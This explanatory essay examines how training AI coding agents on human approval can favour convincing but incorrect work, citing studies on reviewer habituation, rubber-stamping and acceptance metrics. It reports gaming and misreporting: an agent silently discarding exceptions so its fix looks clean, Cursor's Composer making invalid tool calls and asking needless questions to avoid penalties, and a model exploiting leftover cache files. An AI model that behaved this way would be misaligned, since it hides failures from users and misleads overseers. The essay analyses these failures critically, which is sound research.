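# AI proposers trained on human approval: when proposals become convincing rather than correct

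## The proposer, the reviewer and the signal between them

Many AI systems now draft work that takes effect only after someone else approves it. A coding agent, for instance, edits a program's files and runs commands on its own, then submits the change for a developer to accept or reject. The companies that build such systems can record what people approve and use the record to shape the next version. If reviewers miss certain errors, the record counts the flawed work as a success, and the next version may come to produce work that convinces reviewers without being correct. How far this happens depends on how well people review the work and how the company uses their approvals.

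Suppose a company runs a program that imports the day's orders every night, and the program crashes whenever it meets a damaged record. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the crash. The agent rewrites the central loop like this:

```python
for record in records:
    try:
        save(parse(record))
    except Exception:
        pass
```

In Python, an error raises an "exception", which stops the program unless other code catches it. The new lines catch every exception and discard it (`pass` is an instruction to do nothing). The import now runs to the end each night, but it drops every order it cannot read and leaves no message. The agent describes the change as "Fix nightly import crash by handling malformed records gracefully". The project's automated tests pass, and the developer, who sees a few tidy lines and a clear explanation, approves it. But the company wanted its orders imported,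 or at least a warning about those that failed, and it will probably learn about the missing ones from customers.

Code of this kind is common. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used static analysis tools, which search code for known bad patterns without executing it, to check 302,600 saved changes that carried an AI assistant's signature. Overly broad exception handling was the most frequent problem, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all issues found. In one case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had wrapped the loading of a data file in this sort of do-nothing handler, which the project fixed within hours. The count has no human baseline, so it cannot show that agents do this more than people do.

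Passing tests are weaker evidence than they sound, because a test checks only the lines it runs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured this for changes by coding agents that projects had accepted. In Python, 81% of the lines that agents had added inside error-catching blocks never ran in any test. (The Java figure is 86%, but it comes from only 43 lines.) Tests that give the nightly import only well-formed orders never reach the faulty line, and a test that checks only whether the import finishes would favour the bad fix. The blog post *Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing* gives a similar example, a function that returns 0 when its database query fails. This function is more likely to pass tests than a version that crashes, but any code that calls it gets the same 0 whether the real value is zero or the connection was lost.

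The *proposer* is the agent in this story, an AI system that drafts a change (code, a document, a decision) that takes effect only if a reviewer approves it. The *reviewer* may be a person or another AI model. In software, the proposal is usually a *pull request*, a change with a written description that waits for review before the project merges it into its main copy. Reviewers have partial information and limited time. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what evidence would satisfy them, and 55.2% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient for an AI-authored pull request, compared with 28.5% for a human-authored one. A reviewer who thinks through the critical cases of the nightly import has a fair chance of asking where the damaged orders go, and a much better chance than one who only reads the description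 and looks at the test results.

A proposal is *correct* if it does what its requester wanted, as judged by a stronger check than the review itself, such as a fuller set of tests or an expert with more time. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied such a check to SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that developers use to evaluate coding agents. Of 100 agent patches that passed the original tests but failed harder ones, 47 contained wrong logic and 35 handled the main case but missed edge cases. For 53 of the 500 problems, the harder tests also required details specific to the reference solution, so they could reject a correct fix. In practice, correctness is always judged by some check, which can itself be wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) collects two earlier estimates of how often faulty patches pass ordinary tests: 12.75% of the patches from one agent built on GPT-4, and an average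 of 7.8% of the passing patches from three other systems.

An *acceptance signal* is any record of approval used to train, tune or select a proposer, such as an accepted edit, a merge or a thumbs-up. Reviewers can approve incorrect proposals and reject correct ones. Developers rejected 46.41% of the fixes that four coding agents proposed, according to *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026). In a sample of 306 unmerged pull requests, the reasons included wrong approaches and failed tests, but also low priority. A correct fix for a low-priority problem can therefore be recorded as a rejection, just as a wrong fix would be.

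### Four routes from approval to behaviour

A model's behaviour comes from its *weights*, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an output and something gives it a score, called a *reward*. The training procedure then nudges the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT this way, with several rewards at once, some for correct answers and some for answers that users like.

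The most direct way for approval to shape a proposer's behaviour is to use the reviewer's decision as the reward. The proposer drafts a change, the reviewer accepts or rejects it, and training strengthens whatever led to acceptance. The makers of the code editor Cursor have trained models on users' responses to suggested edits.

Human decisions are slow and reinforcement learning needs many scores, so developers often collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model then scores the proposer's outputs during training. This is the usual form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed reward modelling as a research direction for building agents that follow their users' intentions. A reward model tends to miss the errors its raters missed, because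 those errors appear in its data with good ratings, and it also makes mistakes of its own. If raters gave high scores to code that discards exceptions, the reward model will tend to do the same. GitHub uses a related arrangement for the part of its Copilot assistant that suggests a developer's next edit. An automated grader scores suggestions against the company's criteria for bad edits, so user approval affects that training only to the extent that the criteria reflect it.

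In the third route, a system draws several candidates from one model, scores them, and shows the reviewer the one that ranks first. Sixteen attempts at the import crash might include a real fix, several broken ones, and one that just discards the exception. A milder variant hides suggestions that users would probably reject. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses 66,329 logged interactions to study which code suggestions developers accept, for this purpose.

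In the fourth route, companies choose among whole models, prompts and products by how often people accept the output. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and acceptance is still among the measures in the live trials that decide whether a new model ships. Customers can select in the same way. The trade publication LeadDev reports that acceptance rate gave them a common measure for comparing rival coding assistants. Choosing a prompt can matter as much as choosing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users. Before restoring the old model, the company rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and it says that this change alone removed much of the harm.

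Drawing candidates and choosing between products both leave the weights unchanged, so a firm can truthfully say that it never trains on user approvals and still sell a proposer that approval has shaped. *Optimisation pressure*, meaning how strongly the process pushes toward high-scoring outputs, varies widely. Picking the better of two finished models exerts rather little, while a long training run with a reward for every output can exert a lot.

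### How many approved proposals are correct

Let *p* be the share of proposals that are correct. Let *t*, the true approval rate, be the share of correct proposals that the reviewer approves, and let *f*, the false approval rate, be the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer approves. Both rates are necessary because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect *f* of 0 but approves no correct proposals. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) likewise scores automated tests separately on accepting correct patches and rejecting incorrect ones.

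Out of *N* proposals, *pN* are correct, and the reviewer approves *ptN* of those. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are wrong, and the reviewer approves (1 − *p*)*fN* of those. Adding the two kinds of approval and dividing by *N* gives

approval rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and dividing the correct approvals by all approvals gives

share of approved proposals that are correct = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

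With *p* = 0.7, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, a reviewer who sees 2,000 proposals approves 1,260 of the 1,400 correct ones and 180 of the 600 wrong ones. The approval rate is 72%, and 87.5% of approved proposals are correct. Review multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct by *t*/*f*, which is three here, raising them from 7:3 to 7:1. If *f* equalled *t*, this factor would be one, the second formula would reduce to *p*, and approved proposals would be no more likely to be correct than unreviewed ones.

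The approval rate is the only one of these quantities that a company can read directly from its records, but it doesn't show what share of the approved proposals are correct. Developers rejected 46.41% of the coding agents' fixes, so the approval rate was about 53.6%. That rate is consistent with *p* = 0.55, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.09, which would make 92% of the merged fixes correct. It is equally consistent with *p* = 0.4, *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.36, which would make only 60% correct. These values are illustrative; nobody has measured them for those agents. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check a sample of proposals by a stronger method than the original review.

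Another complication is that *f* averages over very different kinds of error. A *convincing error* is a wrong proposal that the reviewer approves about as readily as a correct one. Suppose that 150 of the 600 wrong proposals above are convincing errors, which the reviewer approves 90% of the time, and the other 450 are plain errors, which the reviewer approves 10% of the time. Then 135 convincing errors and 45 plain ones are approved, 180 in all, as before. Convincing errors made up a quarter of the wrong proposals but make up three quarters of the wrong approvals. This happens even before any training, because the reviewer rejects most of the plain errors. *f* therefore depends on the proposals as well as the reviewer, and it can rise while the reviewer works as carefully as before if convincing errors become a larger share of the wrong proposals.

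### The argument

The concern about training on approval can now be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Acceptance shapes proposers, by one or more of the four routes.
2. Reviewers approve some wrong proposals, and which ones they approve is predictable.
3. Optimisation finds those proposals.
4. So approved work contains more convincing errors than reviewers suppose.

The idea is older than coding agents. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, described "approval-directed" agents, which take whatever action they expect an overseer to rate most highly after long consideration. He thought the design had real advantages, but he also saw that an overseer might rate an action highly because of a misunderstanding, and that an agent maximising the ratings might find and take such actions. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compares training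 by human evaluation to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a company. The child can judge candidates only by the impression they make, so a candidate with a terrible plan that sounds good may get the job. Cotra distinguishes models that single-mindedly pursue approval from models that feign cooperation to pursue some other goal later. The four-step argument does not depend on either kind of model, because a proposer with no goals and no representation of the reviewer would still drift toward discarding exceptions if that kept earning reward.

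The argument depends heavily on the word "predictable" in premise 2. If reviewers missed errors purely at random, no kind of error would earn more approval than any other, and as long as *t* exceeded *f*, the surest way to score higher would be to be right more often. There is some evidence that reviewers' misses are not purely random. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment with 385 developers in which more complex code made them more likely to accept incorrect revisions, while labelling the author as human or AI made no statistically supported difference.

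Premise 3 is the most open to dispute. Correct work also earns approval, normally at a higher rate, so pressure for approval is partly pressure for correctness, and training could well lead the model to make the honest repair whenever it can. The danger is greatest where the right fix is hard and a convincing wrong one is easy. For example, discarding the exception takes a few lines, while finding out why the orders arrive damaged might take a day. Cotra describes the same disagreement among researchers on a larger scale. Optimists expect that the easiest high-scoring model for training to find will roughly embody what people intended, while pessimists expect that a different kind of model will be easier to find.

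Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, applies the argument to a case almost identical to the running example. He hypothesizes that human raters penalize a crash more than a wrong or degraded result, so training on their ratings teaches models to hide failure. His scanner found 263 exception-handling failures in 955 files attributed to AI and 185 in 955 matched files written by people. This gap is in the predicted direction, but the two groups did about the same on several other checks for concealed failure, and the human code did worse on one. Comparing finished code also can't identify the cause. The agents might have picked up the habit from the code they first learned from, or they might simply get different tasks. A proper test of premise 3 would require varying the training signal and measuring how the errors change.

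The conclusion is also a claim about what reviewers believe, not just what they approve. A team that correctly expects one in eight merged changes to be wrong has a quality problem but has not been misled. Many reviewers say they are already cautious about AI-authored pull requests. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of practitioners reported requiring more evidence for them than for human-authored ones. But this is a self-reported standard, and a survey does not measure how many wrong changes the same people let through.

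## Coding tools trained on what users accept

The argument depends on the premise that users' acceptance shapes how proposers behave. There is little doubt about this for coding tools, because GitHub and Cursor have both described how they use customers' reactions in training. They have also described some of what went wrong, so their accounts are useful evidence of how a proposer responds to such training in a real product.

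### Learning when to stay silent

GitHub first used predictions of acceptance to hold suggestions back. The original Copilot completes code as a developer types, showing a few grey lines that the developer can accept by pressing Tab. By June 2022 it included a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimated whether the developer would accept a suggestion. The model used features such as the programming language and the characters near the cursor. If the estimate was too low, Copilot showed no suggestion. Researchers are still improving such filters. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* recommends tailoring them to the individual developer, though such a filter could also adapt to the errors that developer tends to miss.

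Cursor's Tab model proposes the next edit while a developer is typing. In 2025 the company introduced a version trained on users' responses. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), by RLinf, a team that makes software for reinforcement learning, describes the method. The reward depends on whether the user accepts or rejects a suggestion, and Cursor sends each new version of the model, or *checkpoint*, to users, whose reactions supply the next round of data. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, enough for very frequent updates.

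This kind of accept records very little. When RLinf imitated the method in another code editor, its software counted a suggestion as accepted if the user pressed Tab, and as rejected if the user did anything else or waited ten seconds. A user can therefore accept code within seconds, before running any of it. RLinf had too few users to train on, so it used an AI model to score completions from 0 to 10 instead. After training on about 3,000 examples, a small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 scored by a model in the same family with about twenty times as many weights. Those final scores also came from an AI judge, and RLinf reports no separate check, such as running the code. The small model may have become much better at programming, but some of the gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly.

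Training on accepts and rejects also teaches a model when to suggest nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1, and silence earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *a*, showing it earns on average

3*a* − (1 − *a*) = 4*a* − 1,

which is above zero only when *a* is more than one quarter. Training therefore favours silence whenever the chance of acceptance is lower than that, and the company can move the threshold by changing the points.

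Cursor reported that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These changes nearly cancel out. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 40, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 40. GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next-edit suggestions, which come from a model trained on rewards from an automated grader. The last column of the table multiplies the first two changes, treating both as relative.

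| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1.1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

In every release except April's, the acceptance rate rose by more than a fifth while users accepted about as many suggestions as before, or slightly fewer. A tool can produce this pattern just by withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Developers benefit from fewer interruptions, and the suggestions may also have improved, but the acceptance rate can't show whether the accepted code contains fewer errors.

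A filter can even raise the acceptance rate without analyzing any code. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) tested one that uses typing speed, file navigation and editing activity to decide whether to request a suggestion. The study reports that acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2% while the filter suppressed 35% of requests. Withholding suggestions that developers would have rejected could explain more than half of the rise, but probably not all of it, since removing 35 rejected suggestions from every 100 would lift the rate only to 28.3%.

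GitHub eventually concluded that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it began to optimise also for the number of characters that users accept and keep. An early version of its reinforcement learning then favoured longer completions too strongly and padded them with comments. GitHub treated this as reward hacking and corrected it with a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

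### What companies collect in 2026

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on interactions from Copilot's individual plans unless the user opts out. The data may include suggestions the user accepted or modified and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions, and it cites higher acceptance rates in several languages as evidence that this worked. It can therefore use acceptance both to train its models and to judge whether the training succeeded.

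Business and enterprise accounts are exempt. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) adds that the company does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, although it may use snippets from Copilot sessions in them. The new data therefore come from individual accounts, and some of their owners presumably work alone, with no colleague to review their code. The policy covers what GitHub may collect but not how it will use the data in training. For instance, a model could learn to imitate accepted suggestions without being rewarded for acceptance.

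General assistants collect similar material. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta's AI tools among the products that collect conversations to improve their responses. OpenAI trained the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which made the model flatter users, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

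Composer is the model behind Cursor's own coding agent, which carries out whole requests. Companies mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that the hardest thing to simulate is the person directing the agent. An AI model can play that part, but it behaves somewhat differently from a real user. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real sessions, a method it calls real-time RL (reinforcement learning).

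Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the weights accordingly. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of evaluations, including CursorBench, which uses tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, it releases the checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. Because the cycle is short, the data come from a model close to the one being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data is more likely to keep strengthening a behaviour after it has stopped helping.

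The team tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. The team doesn't report starting rates or margins of error, and the shorter delay might explain some of the drop in complaints. Still, training on users' reactions apparently shifted them in the intended direction.

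These reactions are one of several influences on Composer. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions that rewards correct, succinct and well-engineered code, with extra rewards for style and communication. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes automated tests as the reward for some of its synthetic tasks and does not mention real-time RL. Acceptance shapes deployed coding agents, but Cursor has not published enough to separate its effect from that of the tests.

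### Two reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which real-time RL taught Composer something its designers did not want. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never earned a negative reward. The team fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as failures. The team does not say how it discovered the problem.

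A simpler process could produce the broken calls, which the team describes as deliberate. Suppose Composer almost always fails at a certain kind of task, usually with valid calls and occasionally with a broken one. Training makes the ordinary failures less likely each time they occur, but it doesn't penalize the broken calls because they are left out of training. As the ordinary failures become rarer, the broken calls make up a growing share of the model's attempts at such tasks, whether or not it represents anything about how its rewards work.

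In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, which resembles Tab's silence. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, while a question carried no such risk. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited. Tab's silence does little harm because the developer keeps typing, but a Composer user who gets a question is still waiting for the change they requested. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing edits was falling, and changed the reward function to stabilise it. The team says editing would otherwise have dropped steeply.

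One hack used a broken call to keep a failure out of the training data, and the other used a clarifying question to avoid producing an edit for anyone to judge. They show that optimisation can exploit gaps in a reward based on users' reactions, even in a commercial product that engineers were watching. That makes it more plausible that optimisation would also find convincing errors, though neither hack worked by persuading a reviewer.

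### The "bug report" defence

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time RL creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because any step between a user's action and the reward can have a flaw. But they argue that a model that cheats is more likely to be caught. In a simulation, it gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done. If the reward captures what they want, raising it improves the model by definition. If it doesn't, each attempted hack "becomes a bug report", exposing a fault that the engineers can fix.

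Differences in users' projects and habits also support this view, because a trick that works on one user may fail on the next, whereas a flaw in a benchmark is there every time the model meets the task. Real sessions also leave no gap between training and use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then try tricks for a better reward. Cursor's five-hour cycle also lets it correct a bad incentive quickly once it knows about it.

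The difficulty is detecting the problem. Software can recognise an invalid tool call automatically, and a falling edit rate appears on a chart. But if Composer made the bad fix to the nightly import, the user would keep the edit and move on. The share of edits that persist would go up, complaints would go down, and the edit rate would look normal. This would look like an improvement on all of Cursor's published measures, so nobody would receive a bug report until someone noticed the missing orders, and by then it might be hard to connect them with one edit among millions.

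The contrast with simulation is also weaker than the defence suggests. While training Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks, Cursor found the model recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and, in another task, decompiling Java code to reconstruct an interface. AI monitoring tools helped the engineers find both. Monitoring also caught the clarifying questions in real-time RL, and the same kind of monitoring works in a simulation. This is the only discovery that Cursor explains in its account of real-time RL, and the company does not credit users' complaints with it.

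CursorBench offers some independent protection because it tests each checkpoint on tasks whose results don't depend on the latest users' reactions. It would probably catch a general decline in coding ability. But a model that had become slightly more likely to hide failures could still pass if few of the tasks tested for that.

### What it means when an edit persists

The best reply to this objection is that Cursor also measures what happens after users accept code. Its Keep Rate is the share of an agent's code that remains in the codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. The company treats a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and a user pasting in a stack trace (the report a program prints when it crashes) as a reliable sign of failure.

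Later measures catch errors that a quick look misses, because the user may run the code, see it fail and remove it. The benefit depends on whether users discover the error before the measurement. The earlier example had 1,260 correct approvals and 180 wrong ones, of which 135 were convincing errors and 45 were plain. Suppose that users keep all the correct changes but soon remove 80% of the plain errors and 20% of the convincing ones, which may also be harder to notice in use. Then 9 plain errors and 108 convincing ones remain. The share of wrong changes falls from 12.5% to about 8.5%, but convincing errors now make up 92% of the wrong changes, compared with 75% before. A reward based on persistence would penalise most of the plain errors but still treat four fifths of the approved convincing ones as successes.

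Code that hides failures has an advantage. If the nightly import crashes again, the user can paste the stack trace into the conversation, and Cursor counts a failure, but an import that discards its exceptions leaves no stack trace to paste. An honest repair that warns about damaged orders might draw more follow-up messages than the faulty one, because the user has a problem to ask about. Composer currently receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, according to Jackson and colleagues. The import runs only once a night, so the feedback may arrive before the next run. They expect agents to work for longer before returning to the user, which would make feedback rarer but let the user judge a complete outcome. Even then, the user may judge it long before any customer reports a missing order.

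An edit can also persist because nobody has looked at it. *The Pulse*, a newsletter from The Pragmatic Engineer, reports from Cursor's data that the share of its developers who let agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in one month. Some may still inspect the code later. For those who don't, a high Keep Rate shows only that no problem has yet been visible enough to make them return to the code.

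## Approval without inspection

*Rubber-stamping* means approving a proposal without inspecting it enough to notice an error. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated hiring by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a recruitment tool that scores applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The tool has in effect made the decision to reject them. Since the same manager may review the green applicants properly, it is better to apply the term to individual decisions than to reviewers.

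Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example (*p* = 0.7, *t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3) inspects only half of the proposals and approves the rest unread. Then *t* rises to 0.95 and *f* to 0.65. The approval rate increases from 72% to 86%, but the share of approved proposals that are correct falls from 87.5% to about 77%. A company that tracked only the approval rate would think its proposer had improved.

Approving proposals without reading them weakens the acceptance signal. Here it shrinks the gap between *t* and *f* from 60 percentage points to 30, so training favours correct work less strongly. Unread approvals don't favour convincing errors over plain ones, because they let every kind of error through. But reviewers who rubber-stamp proposals often glance at the description, the size of the change and the test results. Training on such approvals rewards proposals that look good in those respects,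 as the faulty fix to the nightly import did.

### Trust, overload and missing reviewers

A high approval rate is poor evidence of rubber-stamping, because a reviewer may approve nearly everything for good reason. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an AI model at OpenAI that decides whether a coding agent may act outside its restricted workspace. It approves about 99% of requests because most are harmless, yet it rejected 90.3% of the test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Doctors who order drugs by computer similarly dismiss most of the warnings they see. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average dismissal rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, and assessors judged anywhere from 29.4% to 100% of the dismissals appropriate.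 Trust is justified when a stronger check has shown that the proposals are nearly always right, but an approval record doesn't include that check.

An overloaded reviewer may want to inspect but lack the time or the information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved all actions in advance, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

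Better proposers don't necessarily relieve the overload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical review agency that halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. Overloaded reviewers can also refuse the work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), practitioners described deferring, redirecting or rejecting AI-authored pull requests that left them to do the explaining and testing.

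Sometimes no second person is involved. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the account that submitted a pull request also merged it in 77.51% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.63% of merged human ones. Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) found at a London startup that agents can submit approvals through a developer's account, so even a recorded approval may not come from a person.

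### How often agents' pull requests get a review

The largest of these counts comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). It found no recorded review for 20,621 of them, or 61%. Of the 12,975 with a review, about 10% were reviewed only by people, 59% only by AI tools, and the rest by both.

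However, some projects review far more than others, so Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories.

| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 38.6% | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| With some human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
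| Human-only, as a share of those reviewed | 10.1% | 8.1% | 25.2% |

In the shared projects, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to have a review than human ones, and people took part about equally often. Subtracting the shared projects from the total leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, 74% of which had no recorded review. The 61% therefore depends heavily on which projects the agents were working in, and it doesn't show that maintainers approve agents' code unchecked while checking their colleagues'.

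The reviews did differ in form. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests in the shared projects were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of their comments on human pull requests. None of these counts measures inspection directly. Duma and colleagues had to count a silent approval as no review, even if the maintainer had read every line, and their category for human review includes a bare "thanks". They did not assess the quality of the code.

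Deciding who counts as a reviewer is also difficult. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. That developer did not write the code but asked for it, and may be keen to see it merged. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

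Whether code gets reviewed may depend more on the habits of individual developers than on whether an AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors were responsible for much of it. The review rate fell below 30% for people who ran fleets of agents.

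### Habituation over seven months

If people drift into rubber-stamping, the same reviewer should inspect less as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, mostly from the first half of 2025. The reviews came from 400 people who had each completed at least ten. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in each person's earlier period to 36.8% in the later one. The rates are low because many reviews contain only comments. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

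When the reviews are sorted into ten groups, from least to most experienced reviewer at the time, approval rises from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fall from 11.2% to 5.6%. The smaller rise between the two periods is probably the safer estimate, because each reviewer appears in both periods, while the most active reviewers may be overrepresented in the later groups.

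Reviewers also wrote less. Inline comments, which attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79, a drop of 22%, and the number of words in them fell by 28%. Much of this decline came from reviewers whose approval rates had risen by more than ten percentage points. They left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while reviewers with stable approval rates left about as many as before. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That time includes waiting in a queue, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

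To check whether these reviewers had just become more lenient about everything, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-authored pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work 30.7% of the time and people's work 37.8% of the time. By June, they approved agents' work about ten percentage points more often, and approval of human work had fallen to 29.1%. The control compares monthly totals and doesn't follow individuals, but it makes general leniency an unlikely explanation.

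Yu and colleagues consider three other explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience to trust the agents more. A growing backlog may have delayed their decisions and made them more likely to approve. Or approving may have become a reflex, with less inspection each time. They favour the third explanation because they think a reviewer who had only gained trust would approve more often but still inspect as deeply.

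This reasoning is not very convincing, because people tend to comment on code when they see something wrong with it. If the agents' code improved during those months, reviewers would comment less and approve more even if they read every line as carefully as before. The human-authored control can't rule this out, because better agents would raise approval only for agents' work. Yu and colleagues found that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against this explanation. But each person's experience grows over time, so the two are hard to separate, and experienced users may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions.

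The study doesn't directly measure code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and the approval formula shows why this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers at first approved 60% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones. An approval rate of 27.9% would then mean that about 36% of proposals were correct. The rise to 42.4% could mean that this share had grown to about 65% while reviewers stayed equally careful. It could equally mean that the share was unchanged and the false approval rate had more than tripled, to about 33%.

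There is also evidence against a general decline in attention. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed code and found that they looked at it longer when a label said an AI had written it. For one 25-line block, the label added 15 seconds, or 60%. This shows that people can be more careful with AI code, but perhaps not that they would stay so after reviewing dozens of pull requests in a month.

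The trend in actual projects is also disputed. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% by early 2026, which they see as contrary to the habituation result. The two findings are compatible, because the first measures whether any person reviewed a change and the second measures how repeat reviewers voted. A project could start requiring human approval for every change while each reviewer reads less.

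### A dangerous command among routine ones

An experiment can avoid the problem of unknown quality by using a proposal that is certainly wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one with 1,053 paid professional testers. Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command, and the testers answered these prompts while working on coding tasks. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a single prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.)

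Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An AI classifier that Anthropic offers as a replacement for the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six of the commands that the classifier allowed.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is stronger evidence of habituation than rising approval on GitHub, because approving these commands was always a mistake. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic reported that the dangerous prompt's position was random. Without random placement, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts might include more who clicked through quickly from the start.

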